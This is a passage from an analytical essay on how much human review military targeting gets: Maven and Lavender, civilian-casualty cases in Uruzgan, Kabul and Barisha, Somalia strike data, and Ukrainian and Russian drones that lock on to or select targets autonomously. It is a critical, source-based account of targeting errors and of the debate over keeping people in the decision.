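Neither the time nor the number of people spent on each target is public. The figure of 20 people often cited for Maven comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Tech Brew applies the figure to the war in Iran, but the assessment predates that war. It also gives no figure for how many targets either cell misidentified. The Iraq cell handled time-critical targets, which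 may soon move, whereas many of the first day's targets in Iran were probably fixed sites.

As an illustration, suppose 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each working eight hours and taking separate targets. Each target would get 9.6 minutes. If two people had to check every target, each person would have under five minutes per target. If 19 of the 20 were busy matching weapons and writing orders, the remaining reviewer would have 29 seconds per target. A staff of 2,000 doing nothing but review could spend 16 person-hours on each target.

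The same small cell could give a target almost ten minutes or barely more than Lavender's 20 seconds, depending on how the commander divides the work. Maven's user count doesn't show how many people review each target. CSIS infers that the platform has around 80,000 users, but they include staff across the US military, the intelligence agencies and NATO allies, and most of them have presumably never reviewed a target in Iran.

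Planners may also have started reviewing fixed sites weeks before the strikes, and Albergotti's sources said a final check normally takes place in the last 24 to 48 hours. Two days instead of one would give the 20 reviewers about 19 minutes per target. After three weeks the campaign slowed and settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, citing CSIS. At that pace, the same hypothetical reviewers would have had between 19 and 32 minutes for each target. If haste caused mistakes, they should be concentrated on the first day. The Minab strike happened that day, but one case is too few to establish a pattern.

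### Who checks the target and who can refuse

In a Ukrainian drone strike watched on video, at least three people usually judge the target: the person who posts it to Delta, the commander who approves the attack and the pilot who flies the drone. All of them can see live or very recent video. If the pilot refuses, the refusal takes effect immediately because he is steering the drone.

The people who observe a target are less independent than their number suggests. Andreasen's Modern War Institute article describes it as a strength that a strike crew inherits the work of everyone who has already observed the target. This saves effort, but the crew also inherits any mistake the first observer made. The three units that went after the Russian soldier on the tree line all started from one duty officer's identification. Each new pilot did bring a fresh camera view, which is the most independent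 part of the process.

In Gaza, the army's rules also call for three people, but according to the officers, there was only one brief check of the target's identity, which an officer made using a record and a voice. He could reject a name, but his orders gave him little freedom to do so. The people who later assessed the civilian harm relied on the identification he had approved. An aircrew could in principle abandon the attack, but could not see who was in the house.

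In the American chain, an analyst can see a new detection on a live feed and reject it. For a site on an existing list, the analysts, lawyers and commander may all be reading the same entry. The commander can refuse the strike, but it is less clear whether an analyst with doubts can delay it or only report those doubts.

The independence of checkers matters more than their number. If three checkers each miss one wrong target in five and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same one only once in 125 cases. If they all rely on one faulty record, they tend to miss the same targets, and the combined failure rate stays close to one in five. A fourth checker reading that record would barely help, but one with a current photograph might catch some of the errors the others missed.

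### How far volume explains the difference

Volume alone does not determine the quality of the check. The most cursory check that anyone has described is Israel's, yet Israel has the lowest strike rate of the three armies compared here. Its 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023 come to a little over 300 a day. The United States struck about 1,000 targets on its busiest reported day in Iran, and Ukraine records about 8,300 drone hits a day. Ukraine's count includes repeat hits and hits on small drones, which are not equivalent to a house full of people. But its hits on soldiers alone ran at more than 1,300 a day in October, which is still higher than the American and Israeli figures.

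It matters more whether the number of people looking grows with the number of strikes. The pilot of a hand-flown drone also watches the target, so a Ukrainian unit that wants twice as many attacks needs roughly twice as much of its pilots' time. A bomb or cruise missile can reach a set of coordinates without anyone watching the target. A command can therefore double its strikes without adding reviewers, and software that produces targets faster makes this easier. High volume then cuts the time for each target, but only because the command has chosen not to add reviewers or slow down.

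Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to find new evidence. With ten minutes, an Israeli officer could have opened the intelligence behind a name. At Minab, a reviewer could have studied the database entry for ten hours without learning about the school, but might have found it in a few minutes by checking other sources.

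## What a live video view can and cannot establish

Live video shows a crew what is at the target now, but people can watch for hours and still be wrong about who is there. American forces made this mistake in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2021, and very probably in Syria in 2019. All three cases left unusually detailed evidence of what the crews saw.

### What the camera adds

The army bombed a house in Gaza seven hours after locating a man there. A drone overhead could have filmed his family leaving. A camera may also show people who aren't in any file, such as children crossing a yard, but it can't show who is indoors.

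A strike can be called off only if someone recognises the problem in time. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a helicopter crew fired missiles and rockets at a convoy, then stopped after spotting brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Stopping may have saved some of the survivors, but seeing the clothing a few minutes earlier might have prevented the attack.

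Live video also allows a soldier to surrender to a crew several kilometres away, whereas a gunner firing at coordinates could not see him gesture. In May 2023, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, gestured from a trench to the Ukrainian drones attacking him. The crew held its fire and dropped a note telling him to follow a drone, which led him to Ukrainian positions. He and the crew later described this to The Wall Street Journal.

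Anitin was fortunate that the drone above him was a grenade-dropping quadcopter, which can hover while its crew works out what a man is trying to communicate. An FPV pilot may have only a second or two to do this, as in the National Guard clip of the soldier who raised his hands and ran.

### What the picture leaves out

The detail a viewer can make out depends on how much ground each pixel covers. Suppose a camera is 14,000 feet from its subject, roughly the height of the drone over Uruzgan, and has a one-degree field of view. The picture covers about 75 metres across. If it is 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 12 centimetres. A rifle appears as a streak about seven pixels long and less than one pixel wide. A 12-year-old seen from the side is less than two pixels shorter than a man.

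Zooming in shows more detail but hides the surroundings. Halving the width of the view doubles the detail and leaves only a quarter of the area on the screen. A crew zooming in to check whether one passenger has a rifle may lose sight of another vehicle.

Thermal cameras make people easier to find, especially at night. In Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post*, pilots near Pokrovsk search snowy ground for body heat, and a Russian soldier's form is clearly visible. But a thermal picture doesn't show the colours of clothing, flags or soldiers' identifying tape. Nets and cold engines can hide equipment, and a wooden or inflatable gun can pass for a real one. Both armies in Ukraine also use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a crew may recognise a tank without knowing whose it is.

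Ukraine does not publish a count of friendly-fire strikes by its drone crews, but an American case shows that such strikes can happen even when many people are involved. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a mission in Helmand province with personnel at four locations, including a drone crew in Nevada and an analyst in Indiana. The article warns that video can prompt commanders to act before they fully understand what it shows.

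Delay makes a moving target harder to judge. If the picture arrives two seconds late, a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour is already 20 metres past where it appears on screen. The link can also fail or become unreliable. Ukrainska Pravda reported that on the Nemesis crew's second flight to the mansion, wind and connection problems prevented precise hits on the hole in the roof.

Someone also has to be looking at the right screen. The duty officer near Pokrovsk watched 16 to 18 feeds. If he divided his attention evenly, each feed would get three to four seconds a minute, although each pilot was also watching his own. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes five American analysts who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot, which was one of the problems Project Maven was meant to solve.

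### Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American Special Forces and Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod in Uruzgan province. Intercepted communications suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. A Predator drone followed nearby vehicles that turned out to be carrying more than 30 civilians. The ground commander could not see the vehicles and relied on radio reports from the drone's crew in Nevada.

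Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same feed and typed their observations to the crew. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based largely on the investigation file, reconstructs the exchanges. At 5:34 a.m., the pilot and camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners also reported a possible weapon. The pilot immediately passed this on.

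Two minutes later the screeners reported a child, and soon afterwards two. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. He told the air controller with the ground troops about the children, but called them "possible children".

The description changed again after 7:30, while the vehicles were stopped for repairs. The screeners counted 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. When the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew settled on early teens without consulting the screeners. The screeners then changed the two possible children to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, so within two hours the radio reports had gone from describing two children to describing one potential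 fighter.

The convoy also included women. One of them later said that men and women had got out of the vehicles to pray at dawn, more than an hour before the screeners reported no women. The drone filmed that stop, and its crew interpreted the prayer as a sign that the travellers were Taliban, although dawn prayer is normal for observant Muslims.

The crew also read other ambiguous sights as signs of a threat. The pilot thought cold spots on the passengers' chests suggested weapons hidden under their clothes. When passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed the rifles were still in the vehicles. When the convoy changed direction after two American jets flew over, the crew thought it might be trying to outflank the troops. The screeners wrote that the convoy seemed to be leaving and was too far away to be flanking anyone, but the pilot did not pass their assessment to the controller.

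The pilot told investigators that he had made the conservative call to keep the soldiers on the ground safe. His concern was reasonable, since an undetected attack could have killed them. But the vehicles were still miles away, and the ground commander had been willing to wait. To use that time, the commander needed to know about the screeners' doubts.

The convoy was under observation for three and a half hours before the helicopters attacked, killing up to 23 civilians and wounding 12. Army general Timothy McHale found that the Predator crew had ignored or downplayed evidence that the convoy was not hostile. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) adds that command posts failed to analyse the situation properly. The night duty officer at the special operations centre in Kandahar had the feed on a giant screen, but McHale described the officer's work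 as "a pretty passive kind of watching". Four officers received formal reprimands and two junior officers received letters of admonishment.

### Kabul, 2021

During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, American forces were watching for another attack on the airport. On 29 August, a strike cell based in Qatar followed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as he drove around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The cell watched him for eight hours and thought containers loaded into his white Toyota were explosives, but The New York Times later found that they probably held water.

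A missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians. Seven of the ten were children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, according to the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, but the strike cell did not notice (Kaufman and Liebermann, CNN).

Said's team reviewed the intelligence and video that the strike cell had used. He found mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief), but no violation of the law of war. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

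Said also warned against judging the cell by what his team could see later. He said in Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to study the material, while the cell had hours. This is a fair point about the child, who was easier to find once investigators knew where and when to look, but it is a weaker explanation for the identification of Ahmadi, which the cell had most of a day to question.

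If the cell had noticed the child, it might have postponed the strike or called it off, but it would probably still have believed that Ahmadi was a terrorist. It could then have targeted him again as soon as he was alone.

Said called the strike unique and told reporters several times not to generalise from it to the wider drone programme. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts that the problems were so limited. The Uruzgan strike eleven years earlier supports that doubt, because its crew had also spent hours collecting apparent evidence for a belief it already held.

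### Barisha, 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. A van came down a nearby road, and Maven's image-recognition software reportedly detected it when people had not. Troops had about a minute to judge the target. The ground commander then called in an attack, according to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book *Project Maven*.

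NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reports that at 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where American forces had attacked fighters moments before. It turned towards the compound, with American troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove another 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

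The pilot thought he saw secondary explosions, which would suggest weapons inside. Three men fled the van, and the aircraft fired at them again. Two died, and the survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, and an advocacy group had receipts showing he had taken olives there in the days before.

The first Pentagon inquiry concluded in 2020 that the men were a threat because they had not heeded the warning fire, but it could not establish what had caused the apparent explosion. There is no indication that investigators visited the site, and they apparently did not contact Barakat. An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record of one. The Pentagon opened a second review, which NPR reported in 2024 was nearly finished, but never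 released the results.

If Maven did detect this van and bring it to the troops' attention, its label may have been accurate, since there was a vehicle on the road. People then had to decide whether the van was hostile, with very little time or evidence. Barakat's civilian status is still officially disputed, but his failure to stop within three seconds was poor evidence against him.

### Expectations and ambiguous movement

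The crews had understandable reasons to expect an enemy. In Uruzgan, there were intercepted communications about an attack. In Kabul, a bomber had killed many people at the airport three days earlier. At Barisha, a battle was already under way. These expectations became dangerous when people treated ordinary behaviour as further confirmation.

An observation helps to distinguish a fighter from a civilian only if it is more likely for one than for the other. A dawn prayer in rural Afghanistan is roughly as likely for both, so it should barely affect the crew's judgement. Suppose a crew begins with even odds and wrongly treats a prayer, a repair stop and three other ordinary acts as each twice as likely for a fighter. After those five observations, it will put the odds that the person is a fighter at 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97 percent, even though it has learned nothing from them.

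A long watch can make a mistake worse by giving people more time to collect weak evidence. The crew in Uruzgan had more than three hours to do this, and the cell in Kabul had eight. The troops at Barisha, by contrast, had too little time for anything to challenge their first impression. Extra time is useful when someone knows what would count against the identification and has the authority to raise it. The air controller in Uruzgan answered "travelled north" when investigators asked whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack.

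The setting also affects how many of the people a crew identifies as fighters are civilians. Imagine a crew that recognises every fighter but also mistakes one civilian in 20 for a fighter. If 99 of every 100 people in an area are fighters, almost nobody it identifies as a fighter will be a civilian. If only one in 100 is a fighter, the same crew with the same camera will identify that person and about five civilians, so about five in six of its identifications will be wrong.

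Most people in a tree line between two armies near Kupiansk are likely to be soldiers, while most people on a street in Kabul are likely to be civilians. Ukrainian crews can therefore identify many targets correctly at the front and still be less reliable in a town. At the front, they have more reason to worry about hitting their own soldiers or someone who is surrendering.

These three cases cannot provide an error rate for live video. Investigators and journalists studied them because people died, whereas a crew that recognises a family and turns away usually leaves no public record. The cases do show that a clear policy of watching the target is not enough to prevent errors, even with several people on the feed and plenty of time.

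### Somalia after Maven's arrival

Better software might catch things that tired viewers miss. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that a member of the Maven team argued that the ten civilians in Kabul would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone feeds. It also notes that the strike took place without Maven's help. Software might have flagged the child in Kabul, but detecting a civilian doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In Uruzgan, human screeners flagged two children and the crew explained them away.

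In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of civilian harm in Somalia after Maven's introduction there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how the Pentagon trained early models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites figures for the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the first period and 153 in the second. The minimum number of civilians reported killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

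Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in the average to 0.52. The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain, because it compares roughly nine harmful strikes before Maven with thirty-odd afterwards, and chance could plausibly produce a difference of that size.

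American policy changed at about the same time. In early 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group Al Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to threaten the United States. Strikes had surged by spring 2017, months before Maven arrived.

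Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when people started relying on it. Kraus recounts from Manson's book that the first operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, although more than half its detections were wrong. Some strikes in the "after" period may therefore have had nothing to do with Maven, and the Pentagon has not disclosed which ones involved it.

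The casualty data is also uncertain. The two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering the campaign since 2007, gives a range of 91 to 167 for deaths that the US had confirmed or for which Airwars considered the reporting fair. The newer analysis must include less certain allegations, or Airwars must have revised some of its assessments. The US military had confirmed only five deaths. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, published a separate warning that using Airwars' data without caveats can lead to mistaken conclusions about trends in American strikes.

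Shabibi is right that these figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer. Maven may also have had no effect on civilian deaths, because looser rules and more strikes could explain the rise. A better test would compare strikes with and without the software in the same period, under the same rules and in similar places. The Pentagon could try this, but outsiders can't without the strike records.

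### Deliberate attacks in Kherson

Live video does not protect civilians from a drone operator who wants to hit them, and it helps the operator follow those who try to get away. In and around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro River from Russian positions, Russian crews have used short-range drones to attack people on foot, in cars and on buses. The UN human rights office found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. The head of its monitoring mission pointed out that the drones' onboard cameras should have made it easier to tell civilians from military targets. In May 2025, a separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that the Russian drone attacks in the Kherson area amounted to the crime against humanity of murder.

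## Ukrainian strikes made without a live human view

Most Ukrainian strikes now come from drones, and somebody usually watches the video when the crew chooses the target. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA that drones carry out about 70 percent of strikes, up from about 10 percent two years earlier, and that artillery carries out 10 to 15 percent. These are one commander's estimates, and they don't show how many drone strikes a pilot watched until impact. The defence ministry's count of verified hits doesn't show this either, because it probably leaves out strikes that nobody filmed.

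### Artillery fired at stored coordinates

A battery can fire without a spotter if it already has the target's coordinates. Kropyva can calculate the firing solution whether an observer reported the position a minute ago or last week. Armies commonly fire this way at dugouts, depots and crossroads, which don't move, or when fog grounds the drones. In these cases, whoever posted the target's position confirmed the target when they posted it.

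A trench will probably still be there a week later, but a howitzer may leave within minutes. An officer can check the howitzer's history on Delta and send a drone to look again before firing. It is unclear whether Ukrainian units must treat a Delta entry as expired after a certain time.

Even a recent entry on a target list can be wrong by the time the shell lands. A shell takes about a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away. In that time, a lorry travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves 600 metres, and a person on foot moves about 80. Without a spotter, nobody sees that the first shell has landed on an empty road or next to a civilian, so the battery has no reason to stop firing.

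Sometimes no one has seen the target at all. Counter-battery radar tracks shells in flight and calculates where they came from, so a battery can fire back. The track is good evidence that a weapon fired from that spot, but it doesn't show whether the weapon has since moved or whether an occupied house is next to the spot.

### Long-range drones sent to fixed sites

For NPR's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026), reporters watched a crew launch at least ten drones from a farm field in about two hours. The drones can fly 800 to 1,200 miles. A soldier checked the flight plans on a laptop before the launch, and the crew left quickly afterward because Russian forces were looking for it.

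That check could catch a wrong route, but the crew had no view of the target. Planners must have chosen the site earlier, from satellite images or other intelligence. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour reaches a refinery 1,000 kilometres away five hours after launch. The refinery will still be there, but without a working video link the crew will not know whether a new shift has started or firefighters have arrived to deal with an earlier hit.

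Of Ukraine's strikes, these most resemble approval from a target list. Someone approves a site from a file, and a separate crew sends a weapon there without looking at the site. A long-range strike can therefore fail as the American strike at Minab did if the file is out of date.

A refinery on a target list is much less likely to be a mistake than a house or a man's name. It is huge, commercial satellites can photograph it, and any change in its use would be obvious from above. Planners also don't have to establish that a particular person is inside, because the target is the refinery itself. No published account suggests that Ukraine uses software like Lavender to choose these sites.

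The harder question is whether a refinery is a lawful target. Planners have to decide this before launch, because a live picture of storage tanks wouldn't settle it. Under Protocol I, the refinery must make an effective contribution to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. A refinery that supplies fuel to the Russian army can meet that test. But the crew that NPR visited called its strikes "sanctions", and damage to the Russian economy is a much weaker legal justification.

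Crews can have a live view even at long range. Fire Point, the company that made the drones NPR saw, also makes models that pilots control directly through a satellite or radio network, according to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026). Crews use these against traffic behind the Russian front. But jamming can interrupt the connection, and a drone that follows a stored route to a fixed site doesn't need one.

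Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026) reported on 6 December that Ukraine is setting up a permanent staff to plan and carry out deep strikes. The staff could keep its files up to date and require a recent image of each site before launch. But if its superiors judge it by the number of strikes, it may have the same reason to hurry as the Israeli officers whose superiors demanded more targets.

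### When the link fails in the last seconds

Many attack drones lose their signal near the target, either from jamming or because hills and buildings block the radio link as the drone descends. An operator of the Bulava, a Ukrainian attack drone, described this in Kyiv Post's *‘Belgorod? Easily’*. He guides the drone onto the target and accelerates. The signal may drop at around 300 metres, but the drone still tries to continue towards the target. Commanders watch the live video and decide whether to strike.

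In this case, the operator and the command post both confirm the target seconds before impact. A drone diving at 120 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in nine seconds. Someone could step out of a doorway in that time, and nobody could call the drone off. But nine seconds is much shorter than the minute or so that a shell spends in the air, and the crew has just looked at the target.

The gap without a live human view can be longer. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine said that drones that hit Russian aircraft in 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal. Parked military aircraft are unusually easy targets for such software because they have distinctive shapes and stand on bases where planners expect to find them.

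Fibre-optic drones send video through a thin cable that unwinds behind them, so jamming can't cut the signal and the pilot can watch the target until impact unless the cable breaks. According to CEPA, these drones still dominated the battlefield while units waited for better AI systems. Crews adopted them mainly to get past jamming, but their popularity also helps keep a person watching the target.

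### How target lock works and how it fails

Target lock lets a drone finish an attack after its operator has chosen the target. The operator puts a cursor on an object in the video, and the software stores that part of the picture. It then finds the best match in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The object grows and changes shape in the video as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the stored picture.

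Those updates are one source of error. If a vehicle passes behind a tree, the tree may briefly be the best match, and after another update the drone may be following it instead of the vehicle. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

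Software that also recognises objects can misidentify them before it locks on. Volkov said that trees confuse it and that it sometimes mistakes glints on puddles for vehicles, so his operators have to double-check automatic locks. If the link fails after a bad lock, the operators can no longer correct it.

Locking on early makes mistakes more likely because the target is still small on the screen. Suppose an FPV camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres, the picture covers about a kilometre from side to side, and a seven-metre lorry is only four or five pixels long. At 300 metres it is seven or eight pixels long, and at 100 metres about 22. A pilot who expects jamming to cut the signal at 300 metres has to lock on from farther away, when the target shows less detail.

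According to Stepanenko, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years reported similar problems in May 2025. The manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. Terminal guidance worked better on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances.

These limits help explain why the experienced pilots in Andreasen's findings preferred manual control. Flying by hand also has few drawbacks while the video link works, which with a fibre-optic drone is usually until impact. Target lock helps novices and pilots facing heavy jamming more. Its use has also spread since Stepanenko's report. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that by August 2026 both armies used automatic locking on a large scale after an operator had chosen the target.

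### Boxes that wait for an operator

With basic target lock, the operator finds the target, whereas newer software suggests targets and waits for approval. Footage that the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard released in late 2025 shows how this works, according to OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, which summarises a report in the German newspaper Bild.

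Green boxes mark possible targets in the video, and purple boxes mark ones the software has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red. These colours are not standard across Ukrainian systems. The software can follow several objects at once, and the operator can choose which take priority.

Approving a box is visual confirmation only if the operator can make out what is inside it. A speaker quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* praised AI for marking a target a kilometre away that "you may not even see". Such a mark is a good reason to fly closer, but an operator who approves the strike from that distance accepts the software's identification without being able to check it, much as an Israeli officer accepted a name from Lavender. The drone operator can still look again as the drone gets closer, if the link holds.

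In 2026 the Azov corps used similar software on roads far behind the Russian front. One of its officers explained the method in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit is responsible for a section of road. Intelligence staff tell the unit which types of vehicle and cargo to attack first, and it sends drones along its section in "hunting mode". Some are Hornets, American-made drones that Ukrainian crews have modified to fly up to 250 kilometres.

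In BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026), Nick Brown of Janes described drones flying to a "rough target area" more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them to military targets. Planners approve a stretch of road and a type of target before launch, but nobody has to confirm a particular vehicle at that stage. The operator or the software must confirm the individual target in flight.

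The Azov officer said that the software can recognise a target and attack it without an operator, but that his unit's policy is to leave the decision "exclusively" to the operator because it does not want to rely too much on AI. He said this is what "usually" happens, and that the whole process could run without a person "if necessary". He did not explain what would make it necessary. The obvious possibility is a broken link, in which case the software would attack without the operator's approval.

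A camera can show that a lorry is a tanker, but not whose fuel it carries. On a road that only the Russian army uses, nearly every lorry is a military target, so a simple detector would rarely select a civilian one. The Russian-appointed leader of occupied Kherson region has restricted civilian traffic on one of the main routes, according to BBC News, which should reduce the risk. But people in occupied towns also need food and fuel, and some of the lorries that deliver them may look the same as the army's.

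### Drones that select their own targets

The best-known Ukrainian claim concerns a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the area without a radio link, searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Operators later inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

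Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy's word is the only public evidence that it killed anyone. If his account is right, a person judged that everyone in the area was a Russian soldier who could lawfully be attacked, but could not have known whether a soldier would be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight when a drone found him.

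Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reported the following month that there were no known deaths from those tests.

The evidence on the Russian side is stronger. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six, found and classified targets, and did not need an operator to authorise the final strike. Stepanenko reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in test configurations.

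On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had selected its own final target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

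Investigators drew this conclusion because the drones used in the attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. They also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. One was unencrypted and held images of the terrain for navigation, along with code that showed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

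The missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone, but not that software chose the target, because a drone following a fixed route wouldn't need an antenna either. The code is better evidence of that. Ukrainian officials supplied much of this evidence, and The New York Times published photographs of other wrecks but not of the drone that killed the three people. Even so, it would be hard to explain the hardware, the code and the radio silence together if the drone had a pilot.

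Operators, not the software, directed the drone to attack a petrol station. Near the end of the flight, the drone was supposed to pick out a propane tank, but it failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching one. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building or seen the people nearby. But a pilot who accepted the order to attack the station might also have gone ahead, as Russian crews in Kherson did.

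Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous attacks may leave no video or operator logs, which would make violations harder to prove. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had more evidence than that warning suggests because the computer was unencrypted, but armies can encrypt the computers used in future attacks.

Russia has kept using such technology. On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. But autonomous guidance can also mean navigating without satellites, so the attack on Kyiv does not prove that software chose the targets.

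### The Ukrainian debate over autonomy

Ukrainians who want a person to make the final decision often give practical reasons. Volkov pointed to false detections. Sergey Sumlenny, who directs a research centre in Berlin, told Bild in 2025 that the front was too chaotic for fully automatic strikes, which might hit Ukrainian equipment. Russian crews also hide guns under nets and branches, and they have painted white stripes and swirls on some trucks, apparently to confuse the software. A person may recognise a truck that the software misses.

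Camouflage is a good reason to keep people involved in finding targets, but a weaker reason to require their approval of every strike. If the software misses a hidden howitzer, the drone may return or crash without hitting anything. Human approval matters mainly because the software may also mistake an ambulance for an army truck, and people could die as a result. Better software would weaken the practical case for approval, but someone would still have to judge whether a lorry was carrying military supplies or a soldier was surrendering.

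Officials who want more autonomy point first to Ukraine's larger and better-resourced enemy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026) that AI was about "our survival" and that Ukraine had to make decisions faster than Russia. Another argument is jamming, since a drone that depends on its pilot becomes useless when the signal fails. A third is manpower, since an operator who must approve every target can handle only a limited number of drones. The Azov officer said that automatic engagement lets a unit launch several at once.

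Russian progress makes the case more urgent. If Russian drones work without a link and Ukrainian ones don't, Ukraine will be unable to make attacks that Russia still can. However, this supports automated navigation and target lock more than letting software choose whom to attack, because those two functions keep a drone useful under jamming after a person has selected the target. The Azov officer also estimated that electronic warfare made up only about 10 percent of Russian efforts to stop drones in his campaign. Much of the rest consisted of nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns, and removing the operator does little to help a drone get past a net.

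Tsvok told the Associated Press that the aim was efficiency and that it was "not about reaching 100% autonomy". Euromaidan Press reports that he also said Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human still makes the final decision. These statements are hard to reconcile with the tests in Crimea, unless he distinguishes between an experiment and a weapon that Ukraine intends to field.

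The rules are also less clear than the official statements. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, wrote in August 2026 that defence ministry rules ban fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also wrote in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the ministry has an operating rule but no wider policy.

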